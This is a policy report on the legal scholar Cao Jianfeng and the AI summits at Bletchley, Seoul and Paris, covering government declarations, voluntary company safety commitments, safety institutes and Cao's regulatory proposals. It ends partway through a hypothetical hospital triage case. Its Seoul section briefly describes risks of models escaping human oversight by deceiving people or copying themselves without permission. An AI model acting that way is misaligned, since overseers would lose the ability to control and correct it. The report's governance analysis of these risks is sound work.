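# Cao Jianfeng on the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

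## Cao Jianfeng, his writings and the three summits

Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), who uses the name Jeff Cao in English, is a Chinese legal scholar. He writes on the law, ethics and governance of artificial intelligence and teaches at Shenzhen University Law School. From 2015 to 2026 he worked at Tencent Research Institute, the policy research arm of the Chinese internet company Tencent. During those years governments held international AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The summits produced government declarations and voluntary safety promises by companies, and alongside them several countries set up national institutes to test advanced models.

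Cao's view of the summits is unknown for now, though he has set out his views on how to regulate AI in writing about other subjects. Searches pairing his name with each of the three summits, and with the national institutes, found nothing by him about any of them. The searches did not thoroughly cover Chinese law journals, columns on Chinese news portals or Tencent's own site. Those are the places where a Tencent lawyer would be most likely to publish such a commentary, so one may well exist.

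### Career

Cao has a doctorate in law from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Jianfeng Cao*. He is an associate professor at Shenzhen and a research fellow at the university's Institute for Law and Technology. He sits on the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a national learned society, and is vice-chair of the equivalent committee in Shenzhen's AI association. He is also an expert member of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance. An older profile from his Tencent years, the World Economic Forum's *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*, also lists research and guest posts at two Shanghai universities and a seat on the council of a Guangdong provincial law society. These are academic and professional bodies, and neither profile lists a post with a regulator.

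The two profiles of Cao differ on how much he has published. The Berggruen Institute credits him with dozens of papers and commentaries and with leading more than a dozen industry reports, while the World Economic Forum credits him with hundreds of papers and articles. CNKI, China's main academic database, put him in the top 1% of cited legal scholars in both 2024 and 2025.

Cao's Tencent post matters for reading anything he wrote about AI developers before 2026, because Tencent builds large language models, which it markets as Hunyuan. Tencent Research Institute is part of the company, and its dean, Si Xiao, is a Tencent vice president who runs the firm's industry analysis and policy research, according to *Jason 个人信息* (2026), a biographical note from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI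 scientist and the head of a new department for large language models, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026).

Tencent has a direct stake in the summits' results, too. It was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes these as closely mirroring the promises companies made in Seoul. A Tencent researcher writing about what developers should test or disclose was therefore writing about rules for his own employer. That is a good reason to check whether an argument suits the company, but it isn't evidence of what Cao thought. The World Economic Forum profile treats the same position as an advantage, on the ground that industry experience and contact with policymakers help him see the issues as a whole.

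### Signed articles and institute reports

Cao's most useful text for this report is a short essay of August 2026, "当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？" ("When algorithms take part in decisions, how can safety be ensured?"), which proposes five safeguards. It belongs to *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026) ("Answering the questions of the age on AI's development"), a group of essays by different scholars in *Qunzhong* (群众), the journal of the Communist Party's Jiangsu provincial committee. Cao wrote his piece alone and signed it as a Shenzhen University academic. He doesn't name any of the three summits or the institutes in it. A contributor to a Party journal has little room to quarrel with official policy, so readers can infer very little from silence there about a Chinese position.

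An earlier article, *Who is responsible for AI accidents*, carries Cao's Tencent byline and circulates in English on Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. It discusses legal responsibility when products such as robotaxis, companion apps and humanoid robots cause harm. Cao remarks in the opening that the rapid progress of large models has set "AI accelerationism" against "AI value alignment". Accelerationists want to build faster. Value alignment (价值对齐) means making a system's aims and behaviour agree with human goals, values and ethics. The remark belongs to the same period of debate as the summits, but it is about the field as a whole. ChinaFile's *Jeff Cao* (2018) lists him as a participant in an online discussion about the costs of China's rise in AI, held in July 2018, five years before Bletchley.

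Tencent Research Institute's reports need separate treatment because many people write them and the company publishes them. Two from 2024 are the most likely to contain a passage on the summits. The first, 大模型安全与伦理研究报告2024 ("Research report on the safety and ethics of large models 2024"), came out in January, less than three months after Bletchley. The institute wrote it with the team building Tencent's Hunyuan model, the company's Zhuque security lab, a school at Tsinghua University and a laboratory at Zhejiang University, according to *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024), an entry in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The entry does not mention Cao.

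He probably did contribute to the second, Tencent Research Institute's *走进“机器外脑”时代* (2024) ("Entering the age of the 'machine external brain'"), which was out by July 2024, two months after Seoul. The last of the ten trends in large models it describes is the alignment of machines with humans. In a single sentence, the report presents alignment as both a competitive strength for large-model products and a matter on which the future of general AI depends. The commercial claim is to be expected from a publication with several Tencent executives on its editorial board. Cao has also written about value alignment under his own name, and the views in that signed work are the ones to attribute to him.

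### The three summits

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The participating countries released their declaration on the opening day, as Meyer (2023) reported in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with most of the meetings online, according to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, at the end of nearly a week of related events. Only the first summit's official name contains the word "safety". China sent a vice-minister of science and technology to Bletchley, according to Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI statement"), and a vice premier to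 Paris, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025).

### Frontier AI, *anquan* and the safety institutes

Frontier AI (前沿人工智能) was the main concern at Bletchley and Seoul. According to Freshfields, the term at Seoul meant highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. The definition is relative, so a model at the frontier in 2023 could have dropped out of the category by the Paris summit. It also excludes many harmful systems, such as a program that screens job applications unfairly. Cao's 2026 essay is about algorithmic decisions in general, from loan approvals and CV screening to possible superintelligence, and he never uses the term "frontier" in it. His proposals there overlap only partly with the summits' subject.

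The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is harder to translate because it means both safety (preventing accidents and harm) and security (protecting a system against attack). English translators have to pick one or print both. The ChinAI newsletter used "Security" in its title for Tencent's January 2024 report and "safety/security" for a later study by a state research academy, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The company commitments that Chinese institutions presented in Shanghai in July 2025 had a single *anquan* in their Chinese title and "security and safety" in their English one, as the bilingual text in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) shows.

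Cao uses *anquan* (安全) to mean both "security" and "safety" within one paragraph of his *Qunzhong* essay, where he cites the Cybersecurity Law (网络安全法) and then recommends learning from industrial safety (安全生产). "Safety" is the closer translation of *anquan* in his title, since most of the dangers he lists are errors, bias, deception of humans and loss of control. Misuse, which he also lists, is closer to security.

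The same ambiguity affects the institutes' name. An AI safety institute (人工智能安全研究所) is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and researches how to evaluate them. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes a recent shift from "safety" to "security" in some countries, and some of the institutes have changed their names. The change hardly shows in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so readers have to infer from context which kind of institute a Chinese author means.

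China has a network of institutions instead of a single AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, use its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), the former diplomat Fu Ying used its Chinese name in Paris, which translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and puts "development" before "safety".

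## What governments agreed, from Bletchley to Paris

Governments endorsed a joint text at each of the three summits. These declarations and statements are political and have no legal force. Between 2023 and 2025 their focus moved from severe dangers in the most advanced models to access, jobs and growth. China endorsed the texts from Bletchley and Paris but not the ministers' statement from Seoul, while the United States and the UK endorsed those from Bletchley and Seoul but not Paris.

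### How a declaration works

The host government normally drafts the summit declaration and negotiates it with officials from the countries it has invited. A government that dislikes a passage can press for weaker wording or decline to sign, so vague phrases are more likely to survive than precise ones. A leader or minister then endorses the final text at the summit. No parliament has to ratify it, and a later government can drop it without the formal steps for leaving a treaty.

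At Bletchley the governments wrote that they "affirm" and "resolve", where a treaty would usually say that they "shall" do something. They agreed to collaborate "as appropriate" and recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. None of the three summit texts created a body to check whether governments kept their commitments or set a penalty for breaking them. A government that ignores one of the texts risks criticism and some loss of trust at the next negotiation.

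A declaration can still lead to work by giving officials a reason to meet again and ministers a reason to fund it. After Bletchley, about 30 countries backed an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

The table compares the three texts. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement, which had more signatories than the leaders' declaration issued the day before.

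| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | About 60 countries |
| China | Yes | No | Yes |
| US and UK | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main concerns | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Unequal access, market concentration, effects on work, energy use |
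| Main promises | Joint research on risks; national policies based on risk | Proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the next summit | Wider access; cooperation on public-interest AI, work and energy |

### Bletchley

In the Bletchley declaration, governments wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. This harm could come from people misusing a model or losing control of one that doesn't behave as they intended. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration also covers bias, privacy and fairness, but treats frontier models as the special problem.

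The signatories made modest promises to identify risks of shared concern, build up the scientific evidence and develop their own national policies. They also wanted more openness from developers and better tools for testing. They set no deadlines and no limits on what a model may do. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, highlights their resolution to support an international research network on frontier safety.

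The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that the declaration drew particular attention to the language models of OpenAI, Meta and Google, but the official text names no company. Huanqiu also called it the first international statement on AI, although UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, made the narrower, more defensible claim that countries had agreed for the first time on the need to examine the risks of frontier AI together.

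The Fortune journalist Meyer called the declaration "no game changer" but a solid start, which seems right. It gave no regulator any new power, but the American and Chinese governments both endorsed its description of a danger that many officials had barely discussed a year earlier.

### Seoul

At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a separate statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders presented their declaration as a continuation of Bletchley.

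The ministers were more specific about severe risks than anyone had been at Bletchley. They described models that could give real help to a group trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also promised to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk without suitable safeguards.

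The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), presented the thresholds as its main news. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The promise was unusually easy to check because they had specified what they hoped to produce and roughly when.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) also began to widen the agenda beyond safety. Its title lists innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, and the British press release also stressed both ahead of the French meeting. The French hosts then expanded the agenda further.

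### Paris

About 60 countries signed the Paris text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, more than twice as many as signed at Seoul. Xinhua's *AI summit calls for intl' efforts to establish open, inclusive governance framework* (2025) lists the summit's five themes as AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

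The governments set six priorities in the statement. Five were to widen access to AI, help innovation while avoiding market concentration, shape AI's effects on jobs, make AI environmentally sustainable and strengthen international coordination. Safety appears in the remaining one, in a list of seven adjectives that includes "safe", "secure", "open" and "ethical". The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary promises companies had made there.

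The statement contains no thresholds for severe risk and doesn't discuss biological weapons or models that escape human control. The Seoul ministers had hoped for proposals by this point, but the summit ended without agreed thresholds, and no government faced any formal consequence.

Adoption and investment were at least as prominent around the Paris summit as in its statement. President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of planned AI investment in France just before the summit opened. The signatories wrote about creating the conditions for AI development but did not promise money.

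The American and British governments both refused to sign, for different reasons. The US vice president, JD Vance, said in his speech that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Britain was partly complaining that the statement did too little, so the two refusals were not a joint protest against regulation. The American refusal also followed a change of president in January 2025, as the Biden administration had endorsed both earlier texts.

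### Retreat or useful widening

In *AI Safety in China #19*, Concordia AI credited the Paris summit with promoting development and cooperation, but judged that it had failed to produce concrete safety protocols like those of Bletchley and Seoul. This overstates what Bletchley produced, since governments there agreed on a description of the risks and on research, but not on any protocol that a developer could follow. The comparison with Seoul is fair, because that summit left a definite piece of work to continue.

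Gong (2025) took a friendlier view. *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development*, published in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, treats the statement as support for making AI useful to more countries. A state newspaper in a signatory country was unlikely to attack the text, but the case for widening the summits' agenda doesn't depend on the article. Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise. They are more concerned with whether they can get access to good systems and how those systems will affect jobs at home, and the Bletchley Declaration contained little on either.

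The two judgements are compatible. Paris included more countries and subjects, but it was a step back on severe risks. Governments could have put jobs and access to AI on the agenda and still published a first set of thresholds for those risks.

### China's part

The Chinese government came to Bletchley with its own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier, on 18 October 2023. According to Concordia AI, the initiative supports risk-based testing and measures against terrorists' misuse of AI. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty, equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and talks within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

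Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who led the delegation, referred to the initiative in the opening session. He called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have a bigger voice. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said afterwards that he was pleased China had signed the same communiqué as everyone else. Tencent, Cao's employer at the time, was among the Chinese organisations that sent representatives.

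The list of countries that opens the Seoul Ministerial Statement omits China without explanation. Beijing's views on risk don't easily explain the absence, since the Chinese government had accepted language about catastrophic harm six months earlier. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that it preferred the UN as the place for detailed rules, or that it did not want to join a text closely tied to a leaders' declaration by the G7 and a few partners.

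Three weeks before the Paris summit, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Concordia AI reported that he called uncontrolled competition a "gray rhino", a term for a likely danger that people neglect. He argued that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. He also said that AI must not become a "game for the rich" and that the UN should have the central role in governing it.

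Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit as Xi's special representative. Xinhua summarised his message as an offer to promote development, safeguard security and share the achievements of AI. The Paris statement suited these positions well because much of it dealt with access and international coordination. But France chose the agenda, and this fit with Chinese policy is not evidence that Beijing wrote the statement.

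### New Delhi, the Paris Call and the United Nations

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The Indian organisers kept the wider agenda of Paris, making safe and trusted AI one of seven themes, alongside others such as inclusion, science and economic growth.

AI meetings were multiplying by the summer. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a discussion published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) reported that the UN's forum on AI was making progress. They also saw China as wanting to build alternative institutions for governing AI. If that happens, one government's absence from a declaration could matter more than it did at Seoul, because that government could take friendly governments to those institutions instead.

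Xi raised severe risk again that July, at a world AI conference in China. He warned that AI could escape human control and asked for a global framework based on consensus, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, so it has a reason to collect encouraging statements. The speech at least shows that Chinese leaders were still discussing severe risk after it had left the summit agenda.

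In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Neither the United States nor China signed. The group agreed on no stricter limits than 60 countries could, though a smaller group might have been expected to.

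Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. According to Al Jazeera's November 2026 report, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, he also wanted the framework backed by independent oversight, which none of the three summit texts included. Governments have not yet agreed to his call, so it binds them even less than a declaration does.

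### Cao on agreements between states

No commentary by Cao on the summits has been found, so his *Qunzhong* essay is the best guide to his views on agreements between states. The essay appeared six months after the New Delhi summit but does not mention it. It could not discuss the Paris Call or Guterres's appeal, which came three months after its publication.

The essay touches on diplomacy once, when Cao writes that people must keep the final say over decisions on life, liberty and major interests. In support he quotes, without a source, a phrase about ensuring that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese government had used the same phrase in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Wu took to Bletchley. Cao therefore accepts a principle that Beijing promotes abroad, but his examples are a doctor signing a prescription and a judge giving a ruling, and he does not discuss whether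 states should make commitments to one another.

Cao describes value alignment as a subject of lively international debate and human oversight of automated decisions as an accepted international concept, but the rules he cites are Chinese, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Writing for this collection did not require him to focus on China. Du Yanyong, who wrote the next piece in it, quoted Xi's July speech and called AI governance a common cause of all humanity. The likelier explanation is that the question heading Cao's essay is about algorithms that take part in decisions.

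Cao also sorts risks differently from the Seoul statement. He would regulate by use, with strict rules for systems that help decide on loans or medical treatment and lighter rules where less is at stake. The Seoul ministers wanted to start from what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or why. A government could adopt both methods. Rules based only on ordinary use would put a general-purpose model in the lighter category if people mostly used it for harmless office work, even if it could also help someone make a biological weapon.

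## Company commitments and national safety institutes

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to set their own thresholds for severe risk. Governments at the Seoul summit were still discussing such thresholds, and ministers agreed their statement the next day. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Later signatories, including the chipmaker Nvidia, brought the total to 20.

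Tencent did not sign the company commitments at Seoul. Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, was the only Chinese company that did, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

The commitments have no legal force. Under them, companies should manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open about their methods, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

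### How the commitments work

Suppose a company is training a general-purpose model that turns out to be good at biology. The company first has to identify the severe risks the model could create. One is that the model might help someone with an ordinary science degree make a dangerous pathogen.

The company then sets its threshold for calling that risk intolerable. The commitments give no figure, so it chooses a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of people who can complete a difficult laboratory plan when they have the model's help.

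In the test that follows, two groups of volunteers plan a harmless experiment that requires similar skills. One group uses a search engine, and the other uses a search engine and the model. In the first group, 15% succeed, compared with 45% in the second. This 30-point difference puts the model over the limit.

The company now adds safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and tightening security around the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filter. The company then repeats the test with people who are skilled at getting around safeguards. It can release the model under its own rules if the difference falls to 5 points, but it has promised to hold the model back if the difference stays at 25. In the extreme case, signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model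 at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold.

The company itself chose the risk, the limit and the test, and decided when the safeguards were good enough. A rival with a higher limit of 40 points could release the same model with no safeguards and still keep its promise. Signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations and to take advice on thresholds from their home governments and others, but only "as appropriate".

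Signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, a company explains which risks it tests for, what level of risk it finds intolerable and what it does at that level. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but Zhipu had not. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the rules in its published framework, although the company can rewrite those rules when they become inconvenient.

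### What a safety institute adds

A safety institute lets a government use its own staff to check some of these judgments. The UK created the first one in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The United States soon followed.

In the imagined case, institute staff would ask for the model before its release, preferably including a copy without safeguards. They could use that copy to measure what the model can do, and the protected copy to test how easily a determined user could defeat the safeguards. They might find a difference of 25 points where the company had found 5. They could then warn the company, advise ministers or publish the result, but they could not stop the release, because neither the British nor the American institute has the legal power to block a model. Both also depend on developers for access.

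In late 2024, Anthropic let the UK and US AI safety institutes test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and OpenAI did the same with o1. Institute staff do not profit from a launch, and they can draw on government weapons expertise that companies lack. But they have a reason to be careful about what they publish, since a developer that dislikes the results can refuse access next time.

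The institutes also develop methods that others can use. The British institute released Inspect, free software for testing models, in May 2024. Without common methods, two institutes could test the same model and get different results because they asked the questions differently.

### The network and its new names

At Seoul, leaders agreed to connect the institutes, building on a Bletchley agreement about safety testing. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU backed cooperation on the science of AI safety, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

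The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included Kenya, which had not joined the Seoul statement, and the EU, which counted as one member. Germany and Italy were not separate members. China was not in the network, but Chinese researchers followed it. In a preview of the meeting, Tsinghua CISS put risk assessment and safety testing of frontier models first among the topics.

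Members tried out a joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1 around the time of that meeting and found that small differences in method could change the results. A threshold of 20 points, for example, means little if one laboratory measures 15 and another 25 for the same model.

The British government renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. It still tests advanced models and studies safeguards, but now puts more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute promotes the international scientific report on AI safety. In May 2026 it helped organise an event in Seoul about the latest edition, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

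The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to develop voluntary standards and test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also evaluates foreign systems, including Chinese ones.

The head of South Korea's institute said in October 2025 that its counterparts were shifting their focus from theoretical threats posed by models to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). He thought cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy. The UK was due to take over leadership of the network. The network met in San Diego that December and took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

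Renaming a safety institute a "security" institute makes little difference to testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, which fits under either word. It could matter more for dangers that involve no attacker, such as a model that evades human control, if governments give those dangers less money and attention.

### China's commitments and its network

Seven months after the Seoul summit, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published its own AI Safety Commitments. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy. The 17 signatories, including Tencent, promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open. They did not promise to publish a level of risk at which they would abandon a model. That threshold and the promise to stop are the strictest parts of the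 Seoul text.

CnAISDA followed in February 2025. Concordia AI reported that Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, introduced it at a side event of the Paris summit as a network bringing together China's leading expertise in AI development and safety.

Fu Ying explained there why China had not built a single institute. She said that several ministries, research bodies and companies were already working on AI safety, and that a network would let all of them take part, share information and join international discussions. According to Tsinghua CISS, she also said the network had government support.

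Her explanation is plausible because CnAISDA's members already had staff and laboratories. But a network can make it hard to tell who is responsible. A foreign government that wants a joint test with the UK knows which office to contact, while in China it may have to find out which member has the model, the expertise and permission to share results.

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and colleagues judged that Beijing probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. They noted that Chinese leaders had expressed concern about safety but put innovation and growth first. They suggested judging the network's influence early on by whether concrete commitments followed the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

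At CnAISDA's session on 26 July, CAICT and other institutions presented the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It built on the December 2024 text and added sections on international cooperation and frontier risks, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. CAICT also planned to work with signatories on disclosure and testing. Those plans went further than a signing ceremony, but their value depends on whether companies then published results that outsiders could check. It is unclear whether Tencent signed the July framework too.

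A commentator in *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers the safety and transparency practices of every Chinese frontier company worse than those of xAI. An anonymous source claimed that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities without announcing it, but the commentator puts the chance that it runs tests of the highest standard below one in five. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a partial exception because it published a detailed safety framework with Concordia AI, though the commentator does not count it as a frontier developer.

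These are one person's estimates, and companies may have run tests without reporting them. The complaint about transparency is harder to answer, because even if secret tests may make a model safer, the public cannot tell whether the company kept its promise.

### Cao on company promises

Cao discusses voluntary commitments and national institutes in an English-language article on value alignment in the German Law Journal. Shenzhen University Law School, his faculty, announced the article in May 2026 in *成果推介:我院曹建峰副教授、郭丹阳助理教授分别在《德国法律杂志》第26卷发表英文论文*. He published it as a Shenzhen academic, but the journal volume grew out of a conference in September 2024, when he still worked at Tencent.

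The article also contains the closest thing found so far to a comment by Cao on the summits. In a list of international efforts, he says the AI Safety Summit and the national institutes concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier systems. The list also includes the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the UN's Global Digital Compact, and he sees safety and value alignment as priorities common to all of them. He does not assess the three summits or discuss the Seoul company commitments.

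Cao mentions the Chinese commitments of December 2024 as an example of industry regulating itself. He thinks such promises help turn broad principles into company practice and can move faster than legislation. He also thinks that good practice at leading companies can set an example for the rest, and that regulators may later make successful practices compulsory.

But he doesn't think promises are enough. He writes that companies face competition and may not give up profit for ethics unless someone compels them or users reward them. He worries that some firms treat ethics as a formality or a public relations matter. He also cites analyses that found Chinese AI companies publish less safety research than Western ones.

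In the abstract, Cao writes that China's existing mechanisms "often rely on reactive enforcement and external compliance". He proposes building values into models during design and training, and having both companies and regulators check the result. He wants value alignment to strengthen existing law and doesn't present it as a reason to leave companies unregulated.

Cao recommends that Chinese companies make their voluntary promises more specific. They could pledge not to deploy highly autonomous systems without suitable alignment safeguards, and share data about human preferences that would help others train safer models. He suggests specialist safety teams and joint research with universities. He also cites some experts' proposal that companies devote 30% of their computing resources to safety research.

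Cao's boldest suggestion for industry is an independent test of any very powerful model before its wide release. A group of companies would agree to let experts, perhaps from a university or a neutral laboratory, check the model against shared criteria. Cao admits that this is somewhat radical and that competition would make it difficult. But it would fix the main weakness in the imagined case, where the company evaluated its own model. The experts would still need the power to refuse approval, and the companies would have to accept a refusal even when a rival was about to launch.

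### Cao on the institutes

Cao presents the institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore as part of a growing international trend towards testing advanced models. He suggests that China take a similar approach, but through a body with more power than any of these institutes.

Cao proposes an AI Safety and Ethics Commission that could review or audit AI systems, especially high-risk ones. Its technical staff could inspect a system's design and, if necessary, its source code. Companies developing frontier AI might have to send regular reports on their alignment measures and tests, much as banks report on their risk controls. Riskier systems would have to meet stricter requirements.

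Cao's proposed commission would examine companies and could require them to answer, whereas CnAISDA, which he does not mention in the body of the article, brings existing institutions together. The two could coexist, with CnAISDA developing tests and the commission using them.

Cao also wants to build on China's existing rule that companies must register certain algorithms with the authorities and explain their purpose and effects. He would add an assessment of how well the system's aims and behaviour fit legal and ethical norms. This is more practical than creating a new approval system, although officials would need a way to check that companies had really assessed their systems and not just filled in the form well.

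### Tests first or law first

Nobody can enforce the Seoul or Chinese commitments the way a regulator enforces a law. A company under pressure to launch can weaken its threshold, choose an easier test or ignore the result. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that testing has to improve before lawmakers can write sensible limits. If lawmakers put an unreliable test into law, companies may learn to pass it without becoming safer. The institutes' joint exercise supports this concern. Cao also says evaluation is difficult because standards vary between countries, good data and tools are scarce, and much of the work still depends on human judgment. He calls a better evaluation framework an urgent priority.

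The reply is a good argument against fixing one universal number in law today, but a weaker one against giving anyone the power to inspect. A regulator can require companies to test their models, hand over the results and explain their decisions even while researchers are still improving the methods.

The European Union has taken this course with its AI Act, which covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able under the Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

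Under the Act, the company in the imagined case would still do much of the first assessment itself. The law doesn't set a figure for how much help with a pathogen is acceptable either. The difference is that officials who doubt the company's answer can test the model themselves and order the company to act.

The EU's powers may still leave a gap, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

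The voluntary promises may reach further than the law at this stage, since the Seoul signatories agreed to manage risks during development as well as deployment. Cao's proposed reporting duty would also apply while companies develop frontier models, but he does not say whether his commission could order them to stop.

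## The safeguards Cao proposes

In an August 2026 essay in *Qunzhong*, Cao answers a question Xi Jinping had asked the month before. In his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi put four questions to the international community. The second was how to ensure *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. Cao's title repeats this question word for word, as the bilingual text of the speech from Yunnan's foreign affairs office shows.

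Besides the title, Cao borrows from Xi's speech the phrase about human control that he quotes without a source, and the image of AI as a fine steed that should run both fast and steadily. He also presents Xi's slogan about putting people first and using AI for good (以人为本、向上向善) as the Chinese expression of value alignment, again without naming Xi. Xi also asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which covers much of Cao's section on monitoring. But Xi did not discuss explaining decisions to the people they affect, or compensating those people, so these parts of the essay are better evidence of Cao's own priorities.

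### Rules graded by risk

Cao's essay proposes stricter rules for riskier uses and, within that scheme, five safeguards that he calls seat belts: transparency, value alignment, risk monitoring, human control and liability.

One difficulty is that officials can only grade a risk they have recognised. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) raise this in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), a Fudan University report. They consider grading by use the most workable approach for policy, but say that real AI risks change with circumstances and can emerge unexpectedly. Cao was an expert adviser to the report but did not write it, so its views are not his. The objection matters in practice because China is preparing AI legislation. *中国人工智能立法* (2026) ("China's AI legislation"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, likewise warns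 that a law built around a list of risks could stop reflecting what the technology can do.

An imagined case illustrates how the five safeguards would work. A hospital buys a system that gives emergency patients an urgency score from 0 to 100, and patients below 40 wait. A woman of 52 arrives with nausea and pain in her jaw. The system gives her 31, a nurse accepts the score, and she waits three hours with a heart attack that permanently damages her heart. The developer had trained the system on old records, in which doctors had often missed heart attacks in women. Cao counts medicine as high-risk, so the strict version of each safeguard would apply.

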